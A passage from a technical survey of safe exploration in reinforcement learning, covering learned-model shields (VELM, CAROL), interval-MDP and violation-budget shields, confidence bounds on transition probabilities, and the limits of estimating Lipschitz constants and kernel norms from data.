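SPICE looks only a few steps ahead because its linear approximation becomes less accurate further from the current state. In 2024, Wang and Zhu tried to remove this limit in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*. Their system, VELM (verified exploration through learned models), uses a similar loop but learns its model as a mathematical formula that a verification program can analyze over a whole episode.

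VELM uses symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits data. The search can combine state variables, actions and constants with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sines and cosines. For a cart with a pole balanced on it, VELM found that the pole's next angle is its current angle plus 0.02 times its angular speed. The formula for the angular speed is longer and includes the term

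$$0.3\cos(\theta - 1.58),$$

where θ is the angle of the pole. Since 1.58 is close to π/2, this is almost 0.3 sin θ, the form that gravity takes in the equation of a pendulum. But at θ = 0 the term is about −0.003 instead of zero, so in the learned model an upright pole at rest starts to tip by itself.

To allow for such errors, VELM adds a band around the formula *f*:

$$F(s,a) = f(s,a) + [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon].$$

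VELM chooses ε so that the band contains every transition in the data. *F* has the same form as P#, but its limits come from observations rather than a person. If a later transition falls outside the band, VELM learns a new model.

### Verifying a whole episode

A neural policy is hard to verify even when the environment model is a simple formula, so VELM trains a simpler controller to imitate it. This controller uses a separate linear function of the state to choose its action at each time step. The program Flow\* then computes sets S₀ to S_H, one for each time step, that enclose all the states the controller could reach in the learned model. It describes each set with polynomials and an error margin, which usually fit curved motion more tightly than boxes do.

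If one of these sets contains unsafe states, VELM measures how far the worst state lies beyond the limit. For example, if the speed limit is 1 and the highest reachable speed is 1.05, the excess is 0.05. VELM then adjusts the controller to reduce the excess to zero while staying as close as possible to the neural policy.

The verified sets also define the shield. At time *t*, the agent may take the neural policy's action *a* if

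$$F(s,a) \subseteq S_i \quad \text{for some } i \le t+1.$$

Otherwise it takes the linear controller's action. The limit on *i* keeps the agent from getting ahead of the verified plan, so the plan always has enough steps left to finish the episode. By induction, the agent stays in the verified sets for all *H* steps if *F* contains every real transition.

If each transition falls outside *F* with probability below δ, Wang and Zhu obtain the same expression as SPICE, (1 − δ)^t, but with t counting every step of the episode. For an episode of 200 steps and δ = 0.001, the expression equals about 0.82.

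### VELM's results

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks, six of them from the SPICE paper, with five random seeds each. VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. Its first policy is as unprotected as SPICE's, but its later policies had almost no violations during training.

VELM also interfered less. The table shows how often each shield overrode the neural policy on six of the tasks.

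| Task | VELM | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| Cruise control | 23% | 78% |
| Obstacle | 11% | 70% |
| Cart and pole | 12% | 81% |
| Cart and pole, swinging | 1% | 78% |
| Molecular network | 49% | 79% |

On the cart-pole task, SPICE's shield overrode four out of five actions and still allowed many violations. On the pendulum task, it almost never intervened, although the SPICE paper's own runs had 1,211 violations there. A poor model can therefore make a shield too strict on one task and too lax on another.

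VELM earned about as much reward as SAC, an ordinary learning algorithm with no safety constraint, on nine of the ten tasks. The exception was the molecular network, where the agent starts close to the unsafe states and the shield overrode about half its actions. Computing the shields took 28% of the training time on average.

This is much better evidence for learned models than SPICE's results, but the tasks suit the method well. The simulators move their carts and pendulums by formulas built from the same operations that VELM searches through, so its search space contains the right formula or something close to it. Those operations don't include "if", so the formulas cannot exactly describe a ball that bounces off a wall or a foot that strikes the ground. VELM's largest task had seven state variables, and *Learning to Undo* (2025) notes that such methods often depend on tractable symbolic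 regression, which can limit their use in large or highly random environments.

### Certificates of reward

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, which uses a learned model to prove a lower bound on the reward an agent will earn if an adversary distorts its sensor readings within fixed limits. This bound does not prove that the agent is safe.

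In the paper's example, the state *s* starts at 1, the policy chooses an action *a* equal to its reading of the state, and the adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.5. Each step earns *s* + *a*, and the next state is *s* + *a* plus noise that averages zero. Without interference, the expected rewards are 2 and then 4, for a total of 6. With interference, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the expected next state lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The expected second reading and action lie between 1 and 3. This chain of intervals is the certificate that the expected total is at least 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.

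A real agent does not know the formula for the next state, so CAROL uses its learned model and widens the intervals at each step to allow for the model's error. In the example, if the model's prediction of the next state could be wrong by 0.1, the guaranteed reward would fall from 4 to 3.8.

The theorem justifies this only if the allowance covers the model's error with probability at least 1 − δ in every state and for every action. In the later version of the paper, Yang and colleagues write that measuring the error over all states and actions "poses significant challenges". They instead estimate it from the behaviour of random policies and choose an allowance that covers 90% of the errors.

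With δ = 0.1, the chance that every prediction in a ten-step run stays within the allowance may be as low as 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The theorem accounts for this by subtracting a penalty of

$$\bigl(1-(1-\delta)^T\bigr)\,C$$

from the computed reward, where *T* is the number of steps and *C* depends on the largest possible model error and on how sharply the policy, model and reward can change. After ten steps the penalty is already 65% of *C*. The certified rewards in the experiments are the computed values before this subtraction, so they are weaker guarantees than the word "certified" implies.

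The certificates also cover only short runs. Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots in episodes of 1,000 steps, but it could not give good certificates for a four-legged robot over 10 steps or a running robot over 20. CAROL was still useful as a training method. When an attacker distorted the sensor readings, the average reward of the four-legged robot trained with CAROL fell from 5,697 to 5,362. With the ordinary algorithm that CAROL builds on, it fell from 4,052 to 406.

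### What "verified" means when the model is learned

SPICE, VELM and CAROL all divide the argument in the same way. A program proves something about a learned model with an error band around it. An assumption then connects that model to the real environment:

$$\Pr\bigl(s' \notin F(s,a)\bigr) < \delta \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

When δ = 0, this means *F* is a sound worst-case model, and the proof is as strong as Revel's. The guarantee weakens with each step if δ is greater than 0.

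According to Anderson and colleagues, earlier statistical methods could fail because the model was wrong or because the policy was unsafe even according to the model. A verified shield prevents the second kind of failure as long as it can find a safe action, and VELM's results suggest that preventing such failures matters a great deal in practice.

But no amount of verification can show that the assumption is true. The three systems set their error bands in different ways.

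| System | What the proof covers | Where the error band comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Safety over the next few steps | An assumed limit on model error and an estimate of the linear formula's error |
| VELM | Safety over a whole episode | The largest error in the data so far |
| CAROL | Reward over a short run | An estimate that covers 90% of errors under random policies |

The assumption covers every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. Environments A and B differ only in a move the agent hasn't tried, so VELM's data alone cannot distinguish them.

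VELM assumes that a fairly simple formula describes the dynamics everywhere, which could exclude environment B. Wang and Zhu defend this assumption by pointing out that most nonlinear control systems follow equations made from a few common operations. The assumption is reasonable for a pendulum or a car on a dry road, but it is still prior knowledge, which a person supplies by choosing the list of operations instead of writing an equation. An error band based on past errors can also miss a rare outcome, even for actions the agent has tried often.

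### More recent systems

An agent can avoid relying on a single fitted formula by keeping every model that the data still allow. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the agent explores only with policies that are safe under all the remaining models and that end in a known safe set. It continues until its uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance everywhere it could safely go. This is Fulton and Platzer's candidate-model approach with a whole set of functions instead of a short list. Exploration can begin only if at least one policy is safe under every function in the original set. That set must also contain the true dynamics, so someone still has to justify it before exploration begins.

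*RECREG* (2026) describes three versions of a shield for different amounts of knowledge. If people supply the exact transition probabilities, the shield guarantees safety from the beginning of training. If the agent has to estimate them from data, the shield checks each action over a fixed number of steps, and its guarantees are statistical. The third version estimates the danger of each action directly, without learning a model, and its guarantee is that the estimates converge.

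In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) use separate models for the two tasks that SPICE handles with one. A person supplies the worst-case model and a fallback controller for the shield, while a learned model helps the agent choose the most rewarding of the safe actions. Errors in the learned model can reduce reward but cannot cause an accident. This approach gives up on learning everything, but it lets the agent use a model that nobody has verified.

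Methods that do rely on learned dynamics for safety still need a way to calculate δ from the data instead of assuming it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that existing shields of this kind generally lack finite-sample guarantees, which hold for the amount of data the agent has and not just in the limit of infinite data.

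## Learning bounds on transition probabilities

SPICE, VELM and CAROL assume a limit on the chance that their learned models are wrong. Other researchers calculate that chance from the number of observations. They count how often each action led to each next state, work out a range for every transition probability, and build a shield for the worst probabilities in those ranges. If all the ranges contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the shield's limit on accidents also holds with 95% confidence. This is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

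### Shields built on observed frequencies

The simplest estimate of a probability is the observed frequency. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) uses such estimates to build shields for an agent that starts with no model. After every 1,000 training episodes, the method arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges branches that continue in statistically similar ways. This produces a Markov decision process (MDP), which is used to compute a new shield. Actions without data count as harmless during training, so that the agent can explore, but as unsafe in the final shield.

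People supply the safety rule and decide what the shield observes. In the experiments, it observed the terrain and whether there was a pit in each neighbouring tile, which helps it a lot. On the two largest of eight zigzag courses, unshielded agents were still not reaching the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. Shielded agents did better on average, but the number of falls on the largest course varied widely between runs. On eight courses with slippery shortcuts, the shield made hardly any difference.

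These shields have no guarantee, because a frequency doesn't show how much data it came from. An action that causes an accident 10% of the time has a 35% chance of causing none in ten trials. The observed frequency is then zero, and the shield treats the action as perfectly safe.

### From samples to an interval

Suppose the agent tries an action N times, each trial is independent, and a given result follows in a fraction p̂ of them. Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability *p* satisfies

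$$|p - \hat p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The right-hand side is the half-width of the interval around p̂. With δ = 0.01, it is about 0.051 for 1,000 trials and 0.0051 for 100,000, so a hundred times as much data makes the interval ten times narrower.

Suppose an action has never led to a violation, and the user allows a violation probability of 0.05. After 1,000 trials, the true probability could still be as high as 0.051, so the shield blocks the action. After 100,000 trials, the true probability is at most 0.0051, so the shield allows it.

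Hoeffding's inequality is simple but wasteful for rare events. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, needs far less data here.

| Trials without a violation | Upper limit, Hoeffding | Upper limit, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.163 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.0053 |
| 100,000 | 0.0051 | 0.00005 |

With Clopper–Pearson, the shield could allow the action after 104 trials. With Hoeffding, it needs 1,060.

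A shield relies on many intervals at once, and all of them have to be right. The usual method is to divide δ equally among the transitions. The intervals widen slowly as the number of transitions grows, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Dividing δ = 0.01 among 10,000 transitions widens the Hoeffding half-width at 1,000 trials from 0.051 to only 0.085. But each transition still needs its own data.

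### An adversary who picks probabilities

An interval MDP is a kind of robust MDP in which the transition probabilities are known only to within intervals. Researchers analyse it as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an adversary then chooses the probabilities of the next states, using any values inside the intervals that add up to one. A policy is safe if it meets the limit on accidents whatever the adversary chooses.

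In cell 4 of the row, one gust of wind pushes a stationary agent into the unsafe cell 5. Suppose the agent has stayed put there 1,000 times and the wind has pushed it 100 times. With δ = 0.01, the probability of a gust lies between about 0.05 and 0.15. The adversary picks 0.15, so the worst-case risk of staying put for one step is 15%.

A shield based on P# would forbid staying put no matter how rare gusts are. In game terms, P# lets the adversary choose the next state, so the wind can blow at every step. An interval MDP lets the adversary choose only the probability of each next state, within its interval. If every interval ran from 0 to 1, the adversary could make a gust certain, and the two worst cases would be the same.

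### A shield from old records

The agent does not have to collect the data itself. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) starts from a fixed dataset that an older policy produced. People supply the unsafe states, the target states and a list of possible transitions. The program puts a Hoeffding interval around the probability of each listed transition and computes, for every action, the worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target. The shield blocks actions for which this probability exceeds a threshold θ.

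A learning algorithm then improves on the old policy within the shield, departing from it only where the records contain enough examples. Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. Shielding helped most when there was little data. On the largest benchmark, a version of Pacman with 118,000 states, the ten worst runs with a shield had a higher average reward than a typical run without one, for every amount of data tested.

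The intervals may not explain all of this benefit. The Pacman threshold was 1%, and at the paper's confidence level of 90%, a single Hoeffding interval needs about 15,000 observations to become that narrow. When no action meets the threshold, the program allows the action that comes closest and others of similar risk. So with little data, much of the benefit probably came from the list of possible transitions. The paper's test of safety, whether the average reward is negative, is also crude because a policy with a positive average can still enter unsafe states.

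The guarantee doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, a weakness Heck and colleagues found in other probabilistic shields. With θ = 0.2, the shield would allow the agent to stay in cell 4, because the worst-case risk is 0.15 and the agent could move left afterwards. But it would allow the same action again at the next step. An agent that stayed for ten steps would have a worst-case accident probability of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

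### The violation budget

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this problem by keeping track of the risk the agent may still take. Their shield needs a function β that gives, for each state, an upper limit on the accident probability if the agent plays as safely as possible and the adversary does its worst. To check a candidate β, they apply the robust Bellman operator:

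$$(\mathcal{B}\beta)(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe},\\[2pt] \displaystyle\min_{a}\;\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probability distributions the adversary may choose from. For each action, the operator computes the highest expected β at the next state over these distributions, then takes the lowest of these values across actions. If the result is at most β(s) in every state, β is a valid upper limit.

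This is the probabilistic counterpart of an inductive invariant. If β takes only the values 0 and 1, the condition means that every state with β = 0 has an action after which all possible next states also have β = 0. Those states form an inductive invariant φ.

The agent starts with a violation budget *p*, the accident probability that the user allows. At each step it chooses an action and also assigns a budget v(s') to every possible next state. No budget may be smaller than β(s'), since the agent could not keep to it. If the present budget is *y*, the shield accepts the choice when

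$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,v(s') \;\le\; y.$$

If the agent chooses at random between several actions, the condition applies to the average over those actions.

In cell 4, β is zero because moving left is always safe. With a budget of 0.2, the agent can instead stay put, which leads to cell 5 with a probability of up to 0.15. Cell 5 is unsafe, and an unsafe state always requires a budget of 1, so staying uses 0.15 of the 0.2. If the agent survives, its new budget is at most 0.05/0.85, or about 0.059. Staying again with certainty would take 0.15, so the agent can stay with a probability of only 39% and must otherwise move left. Over both steps, the worst-case accident probability is exactly 0.2.

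ProSh also uses a budget, but it estimates future cost with a neural network, whereas *Robust Shielding* derives its estimate from intervals with a stated confidence.

### What "sound and optimal" means

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call their shield sound and optimal. It is sound because every policy it allows meets the limit on accidents, whatever the adversary chooses. It is optimal because, for every policy that meets the limit in the robust MDP, the shield allows one that earns as much reward. If β is only approximately right, the shield is still optimal up to a small loss.

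This is consistent with the proof by Heck and colleagues that no probabilistic shield can be both safe and free of needless interference, because their proof covers only shields that use just the agent's history and its current choice. In their coin-toss example, with two rooms and an accident limit of one half, a violation budget makes the agent commit before the toss to a budget for each room. If it assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right room, the shield lets it take the fatal door on the left and blocks the one on the right.

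Heck and colleagues describe another approach that doesn't require this commitment. Their shield builds up a collection of permitted histories and actions, adding to it only if the whole collection remains safe. This keeps the guarantee, but once the shield permits one fatal door, it can no longer permit the other. A permissive shield can also require a very large collection.

To simplify learning, the program that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested sets every next state's budget the same amount above β, instead of letting the agent choose its budgets freely. In the two rooms, each budget would be one half, so the agent could take either fatal door only half the time. If only the left-hand door had a reward behind it, the agent would earn half of what the theorem guarantees. The program remains safe, but the optimality result doesn't fully apply to it.

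"Optimal" also refers to the learned model, not the real environment. A policy that is safe in reality may exceed the limit under the adversary's worst probabilities, and the shield then blocks it. The paper bounds the reward lost in this way. Let η be the largest error in the learned probabilities, H the expected number of steps before the outcome of a run is settled, and κ the margin by which some policy beats the accident limit. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, and β is exact, the loss is at most

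$$2B \cdot \frac{\eta H}{\kappa + \eta H}.$$

With H = 100 and κ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 91% of the reward range, which is almost uninformative. An error of 0.0001 reduces the bound to 9%. The safety guarantee does not depend on this bound.

### Where the samples come from

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected their samples from a simulator that they could set to any state, and sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times. One environment was a 15-by-15 grid with bombs and five actions, which requires 22.5 million samples at 20,000 for each action in each state. Many of those samples put the agent next to a bomb, so collecting them on a real machine would cause the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent.

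Abstraction reduces the number of states a shield has to consider. In one version of Pacman, the coins can be in up to 2²⁸ arrangements, but they don't affect whether the ghost catches the agent, so the shield's model can leave them out and use 4,624 states.

People also supply the safety rule, which can involve time. In a variant of the bomb grid, an agent that steps on a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more. The user requires this to happen with a probability of at least 0.99. To check the rule, the shield tracks 22 stages of progress, which raises the number of states from 225 to 4,950.

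### How the robust shields performed

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields on two versions each of Pacman, the bomb grid and a media-streaming task, with an overall confidence of 95%. One shield used the exact probabilities, one used observed frequencies, and two used intervals. One of the interval shields received the list of possible transitions, while the other received only a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition.

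Both interval shields met the required safety level in every environment where the program could build them. The shield built from observed frequencies often fell below that level at small and moderate sample sizes, for example in Pacman, although its agents frequently earned high rewards. This supports using intervals, since the frequency shield used the same kind of data and lacked only the margin of error.

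The margin was a drawback when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pacman, the probability of being caught was allowed to be as high as 0.5, but with too few samples the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet that limit. With somewhat more samples, the agents were safer than necessary and earned less reward. With the most data, they earned nearly as much reward as agents whose shield had the exact probabilities.

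The tests are too small to confirm that agents meet the strictest limits, so the evidence for this comes from the theorem. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged over three random seeds. An agent that broke the medic rule 5% of the time, five times as often as allowed, would have a 46% chance of passing all 15.

The theorem allows two kinds of failure. In ordinary Pacman, the agent may be caught in 5% of runs, and there is another 5% chance that the samples were misleading and the limit is wrong. Together they allow an accident probability of just under 10%. But misleading samples would affect every run under that shield, so an operator with a thousand robots could not count on the failures averaging out.

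### Learning the probabilities during training

Without a simulator or old records, the agent has to gather the data while it learns its task. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues study this case in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A person specifies the states, which of them are safe, and which transitions are possible. The agent records every transition it makes, and after every 1,000 episodes a program recalculates the intervals and the shield.

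Their shield normally allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent could still keep the risk over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. If no action qualifies, it allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. Like the shield for old records, it ignores past risk.

Brorholt and colleagues tried Hoeffding intervals but used linearly updating intervals by default. This method averages the initial interval with the data, counting the interval as a few observations. If an interval starts at almost 0 to 1 and counts as ten observations, then after 1,000 harmless trials its upper limit is 10/1,010, or about 0.01. A single Hoeffding interval with δ = 0.01 would still reach 0.051. The Hoeffding intervals sometimes stayed too wide to be useful, but the faster method has no guarantee for a finite amount of data, so the main results come from shields without a PAC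 guarantee.

The table shows the final policies' average reward and, in brackets, the probability of an unsafe episode. Each figure is an average over 100 repetitions.

| Environment | Shield updated every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another aircraft | 14.94 (12.9%) | 14.89 (8.3%) | 14.72 (7.0%) |
| Passing a predator | −10.74 (9.7%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 6.06 (4.0%) |
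| Sinkholes | 78.71 (5.4%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 57.93 (3.6%) |
| Crossroads | 5.12 (0%) | 5.12 (0%) | 5.12 (0%) |
| Gravity well | −2.32 (0%) | 8.27 (3.9%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

With the default of 1,000 episodes, the risk was below 5% in four environments but not in the aircraft task, where the shield mostly fell back on the least risky actions available. More frequent updates made the aircraft and predator policies less safe, and no single update interval was best in every environment.

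At the gravity well, an agent without a shield learned a policy that was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. A shield that used the exact transition probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, and the agent earned a reward of 19.86. Agents with the adaptive shield were about as safe but earned less than half that reward.

The crossroads task shows why the agent must look far enough ahead. The agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip into danger at any of 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, while no episodes were unsafe with a horizon of 100 steps.

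### Why a cautious shield can stop the agent learning

An interval can be wide because the agent has little data or because the action is risky in some conditions, and a robust shield blocks the action in either case. Suppose the interval for an action's accident probability is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%. The shield blocks the action, so the agent gathers no more data on it and the interval stays wide, even if the true probability is 10%.

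An optimistic shield uses the lower end of the interval and allows the action. This produces data, but the agent takes the risk before anyone knows how large it is. A robust shield is more cautious, but it does not always make the final policy safer. In the aircraft task, it could keep the agent on the first tolerable route it found, because better routes had wider intervals.

Brorholt and colleagues compromised by having the agent, on 5% of steps, pick at random from all available actions, including those the shield would block. When they limited these random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once it had an acceptable route. In the predator and gravity tasks, this kept it from finding better routes.

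Training is no longer fully shielded, and over an episode of 100 steps the agent almost certainly takes at least one step without protection. In most of the environments, it still had about as many accidents during training as an agent whose shield had the exact probabilities. This is a good practical result, but it is not safe exploration in the strict sense.

### The list of possible transitions

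The methods of Galesloot and colleagues and of Brorholt and colleagues, and one of the two interval shields in *Robust Shielding*, require knowing which states can follow each action. Brorholt and colleagues call this assumption "much more realistic than knowing the exact transition probabilities", and for many machines they are right.

But such a list has the same form as P#, and if it is complete, it is a sound worst-case model. These methods therefore start from a worst-case model and add probabilities to it, rather than learning a replacement for P#. The probabilities let the agent take small risks that a classical shield would forbid.

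If the list of possible transitions includes one that can never happen, the shield is more cautious at first, but the extra caution shrinks as harmless trials accumulate. If the list omits a transition that can happen, every model the adversary can choose gives it probability zero, and the stated confidence no longer applies to the real environment.

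## What exploration cannot establish

Nearly every learning method so far has needed both data and something supplied by a person, such as a kernel, a backup controller or a list of possible transitions. No amount of exploration can replace this human input if the worst-case model has to be sound, because data alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible.

### Outcomes too rare to appear

The earlier calculation for test driving also applies to a single action in a single state. To conclude with confidence 1 − δ that an outcome has a probability below some small *p*, the agent needs N independent trials in which the outcome never appears, where

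$$N \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

If *p* is one in a million and δ = 0.05, N is about 3 million. At ten trials a second, the test takes about three and a half days.

This covers one action in one state. The 15-by-15 grid from the previous section has 1,125 combinations of state and action. For 95% confidence that all the conclusions are right, each combination needs about 10 million trials, and testing the whole grid would take about 36 years at the same speed.

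Even then, the outcome may be possible. If its probability is one in ten million, there is a 74% chance that it never occurs in 3 million trials. If a fleet of robots later takes the same action a billion times, the outcome should occur about a hundred times. No finite N brings the upper limit on *p* to zero, so the trials never justify leaving the outcome out of P#. Millions of tries therefore leave the same uncertainty as in environments A and B, which differed in a move that the agent had never tried.

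The test is also dangerous if the outcome is an accident. If *p* is one in a million, 3 million trials have a 95% chance of causing at least one accident.

The test can be shorter if every possible outcome is known to have a probability of at least 1%. Then 299 trials without a particular outcome are enough to call it impossible with 95% confidence. One of the interval shields in the previous section used a lower limit of this kind. But the limit has to come from knowledge of the environment, because the trials cannot rule out rarer outcomes.

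### From one observation to nearby states

A drone almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its observations are useful only if they also limit what can happen in nearby states. The usual premise is the Lipschitz condition that the recovery-based shield also relied on. If f(x) is the state that follows *x* under a fixed action, and d(x, x') is the distance between two states, the condition is

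$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; L\, d(x, x').$$

Suppose L = 2 and an action took the drone's speed from 1.0 to 1.3. At a speed of 1.1, which is 0.1 away from that sample, the margin is 0.2, so the same action must lead to a speed between 1.1 and 1.5. That interval is a sound P# for the new state if L is right and the measurement was exact.

Covering the whole state space this way takes many samples. If each variable runs from 0 to 1 and every state must be within 0.1 of a sample in every variable, five values per variable are enough. That means 625 samples for each action with four variables, and about 49 million with 11, the number of variables in the simulated robot Hopper.

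### Why data cannot supply the constant

An obvious way to find L is to take the steepest slope between any two samples:

$$\hat L = \max_{i \ne j} \frac{\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert}{d(x_i, x_j)}.$$

This is the smallest constant that fits the data, but the real one may be much larger. If *f* is zero at samples 0.1 apart, the estimate is zero. But between two samples, *f* could rise to 1 and fall back within a distance of 0.02, which requires a slope of at least 100. Adding samples narrows the gaps, but a narrower spike could still fit between them.

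*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily high even if the function is nearly flat elsewhere. For the same reason, *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the constant without sampling every point, though they can estimate a lower bound. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) proves that the smallest constant consistent with the data approaches the true one as samples become dense everywhere, but an engineer can't use this result to work out how far off the estimate is after a thousand samples.

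A further assumption can close the gap. In one dimension, suppose the slope of *f* changes by at most M per unit of distance, and neighbouring samples are *h* apart. Somewhere between two neighbours the slope equals the average slope that the samples show, so elsewhere in the gap it can differ from that average by at most Mh. Therefore

$$L \;\le\; \hat L + Mh.$$

With a steepest observed slope of 1.5, M = 5 and h = 0.1, L is at most 2. But someone then has to justify M, which data cannot determine any more than they could determine L. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gets its guarantee by assuming that the unknown function is twice continuously differentiable. This assumption excludes sharp corners but does not by itself give a value for M, because a smooth spike can be arbitrarily narrow.

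Another approach accepts a statistical guarantee. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses a result that needs (1/ε) ln(1/δ) samples, the same count as for rare outcomes. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 300 samples give 95% confidence that the estimated bound fails on less than 1% of further draws from the same distribution. The dangerous spike may lie in that 1%. During exploration, the distribution also depends on the agent's behaviour, so it shifts whenever the policy improves.

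### What happens when the constant is wrong

Gaussian process methods need a similar constant, and an experiment shows what can happen when its value is wrong. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) studies SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying out settings. Each trial returns a noisy performance score, and SafeOpt must avoid settings whose true score is below a threshold. It starts from settings known to be safe and fits a Gaussian process to the scores. It then tries only settings that the Gaussian process's error band and a Lipschitz constant show to be safe.

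The band extends β standard deviations on either side of the estimate. One valid choice after *t* trials is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\Bigl(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\Bigr)\right)}.$$

Here R is a bound on the noise, λ is the noise variance used in the fit, and K_t contains the kernel's values for every pair of settings tried. A program can compute the determinant from the trials, but the user has to supply B, an upper bound on the function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, which measures how rough the function is by the kernel's standard. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for this norm and found no practical way to derive a bound on it from ordinary engineering knowledge. They write that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt had used a fixed β, such as 2 or 3, that no proof supports.

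The consequences were tested by running SafeOpt 10,000 times in each setting on an artificial function with a known norm. With δ = 0.01, the theorem allows about 100 unsafe runs per setting.

| How the band was set | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
| β fixed at 2 | 2,862 |

The test's other conditions favored SafeOpt. SafeOpt's kernel matched the function, and its Lipschitz constant was set 10% above the function's true slope, which no real user could calculate.

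If B is very large, the band may become so wide that SafeOpt cannot show any new setting to be safe, and it then stops exploring. Users can also hardly tell what a cautious value would be, because the norm has so little intuitive meaning.

Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety depends only on a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the noise. If a setting *x* scored *y* and the threshold is *h*, another setting *x'* is safe when

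$$y - E - L\,d(x, x') \;\ge\; h.$$

If a setting scores 0.5 above the threshold, with E = 0.1 and L = 2, every setting within 0.2 of it is safe. The guarantee is absolute if both limits are right, and a badly chosen kernel can slow the search but not endanger the machine. L has an advantage over B because engineers can understand it as the greatest effect that a small change in a setting can have. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leaves practitioners to judge each case.

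Other methods estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this while assuming that the unknown function belongs to the chosen kernel's space. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm that overestimates the norm, and objects that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate as norms. The objection is fair if both must be estimated from data, but LoSBO's use of a Lipschitz constant is easier to justify where physics limits how quickly a machine can respond.

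### The circularity of safe exploration

Even where an estimate of L would be good enough, the agent has to collect the samples for it. Fiedler and colleagues reject such estimates for strict safety because each sample must already be safe when the agent takes it. Any learned worst-case model has the same problem, because the agent needs a limit on an action's possible outcomes to try it safely, but has to try that action or a similar one to learn the limit.

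Researchers know several ways out. Each brings in knowledge from somewhere else or gives up part of the guarantee.

### A safe start and a way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) compare safe exploration to skiing, where a careful skier avoids a valley with no lift out. They allow an exploration policy only if an agent following it can return home, with at least a chosen probability, when recalled at a random time. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case, so their program enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute.

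The agent needs a single return plan that works with the required probability, because a way home can exist without the agent knowing where it is. If the way back is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, and a wrong turn is fatal, the agent should stay at home.

This approach requires a prior belief about the environment. In one grid world, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can climb only one level at a time. One move has a calculated 0.8 probability of being safe, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the return, and the prior treats all five as equally likely. If the blocking height actually occurs half the time, the chance of getting back is only 0.5.

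They also simulated a rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. Its initial beliefs about the terrain came from a satellite map. No route could guarantee a return, because the model gave heights a normal distribution, which doesn't rule out any height. With a required return probability of 0.98, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain as an unrestricted explorer, which soon got stuck in a crater. With 0.70, it learned about 11 times as much. So a safety limit can make exploration more productive in places where mistakes are permanent.

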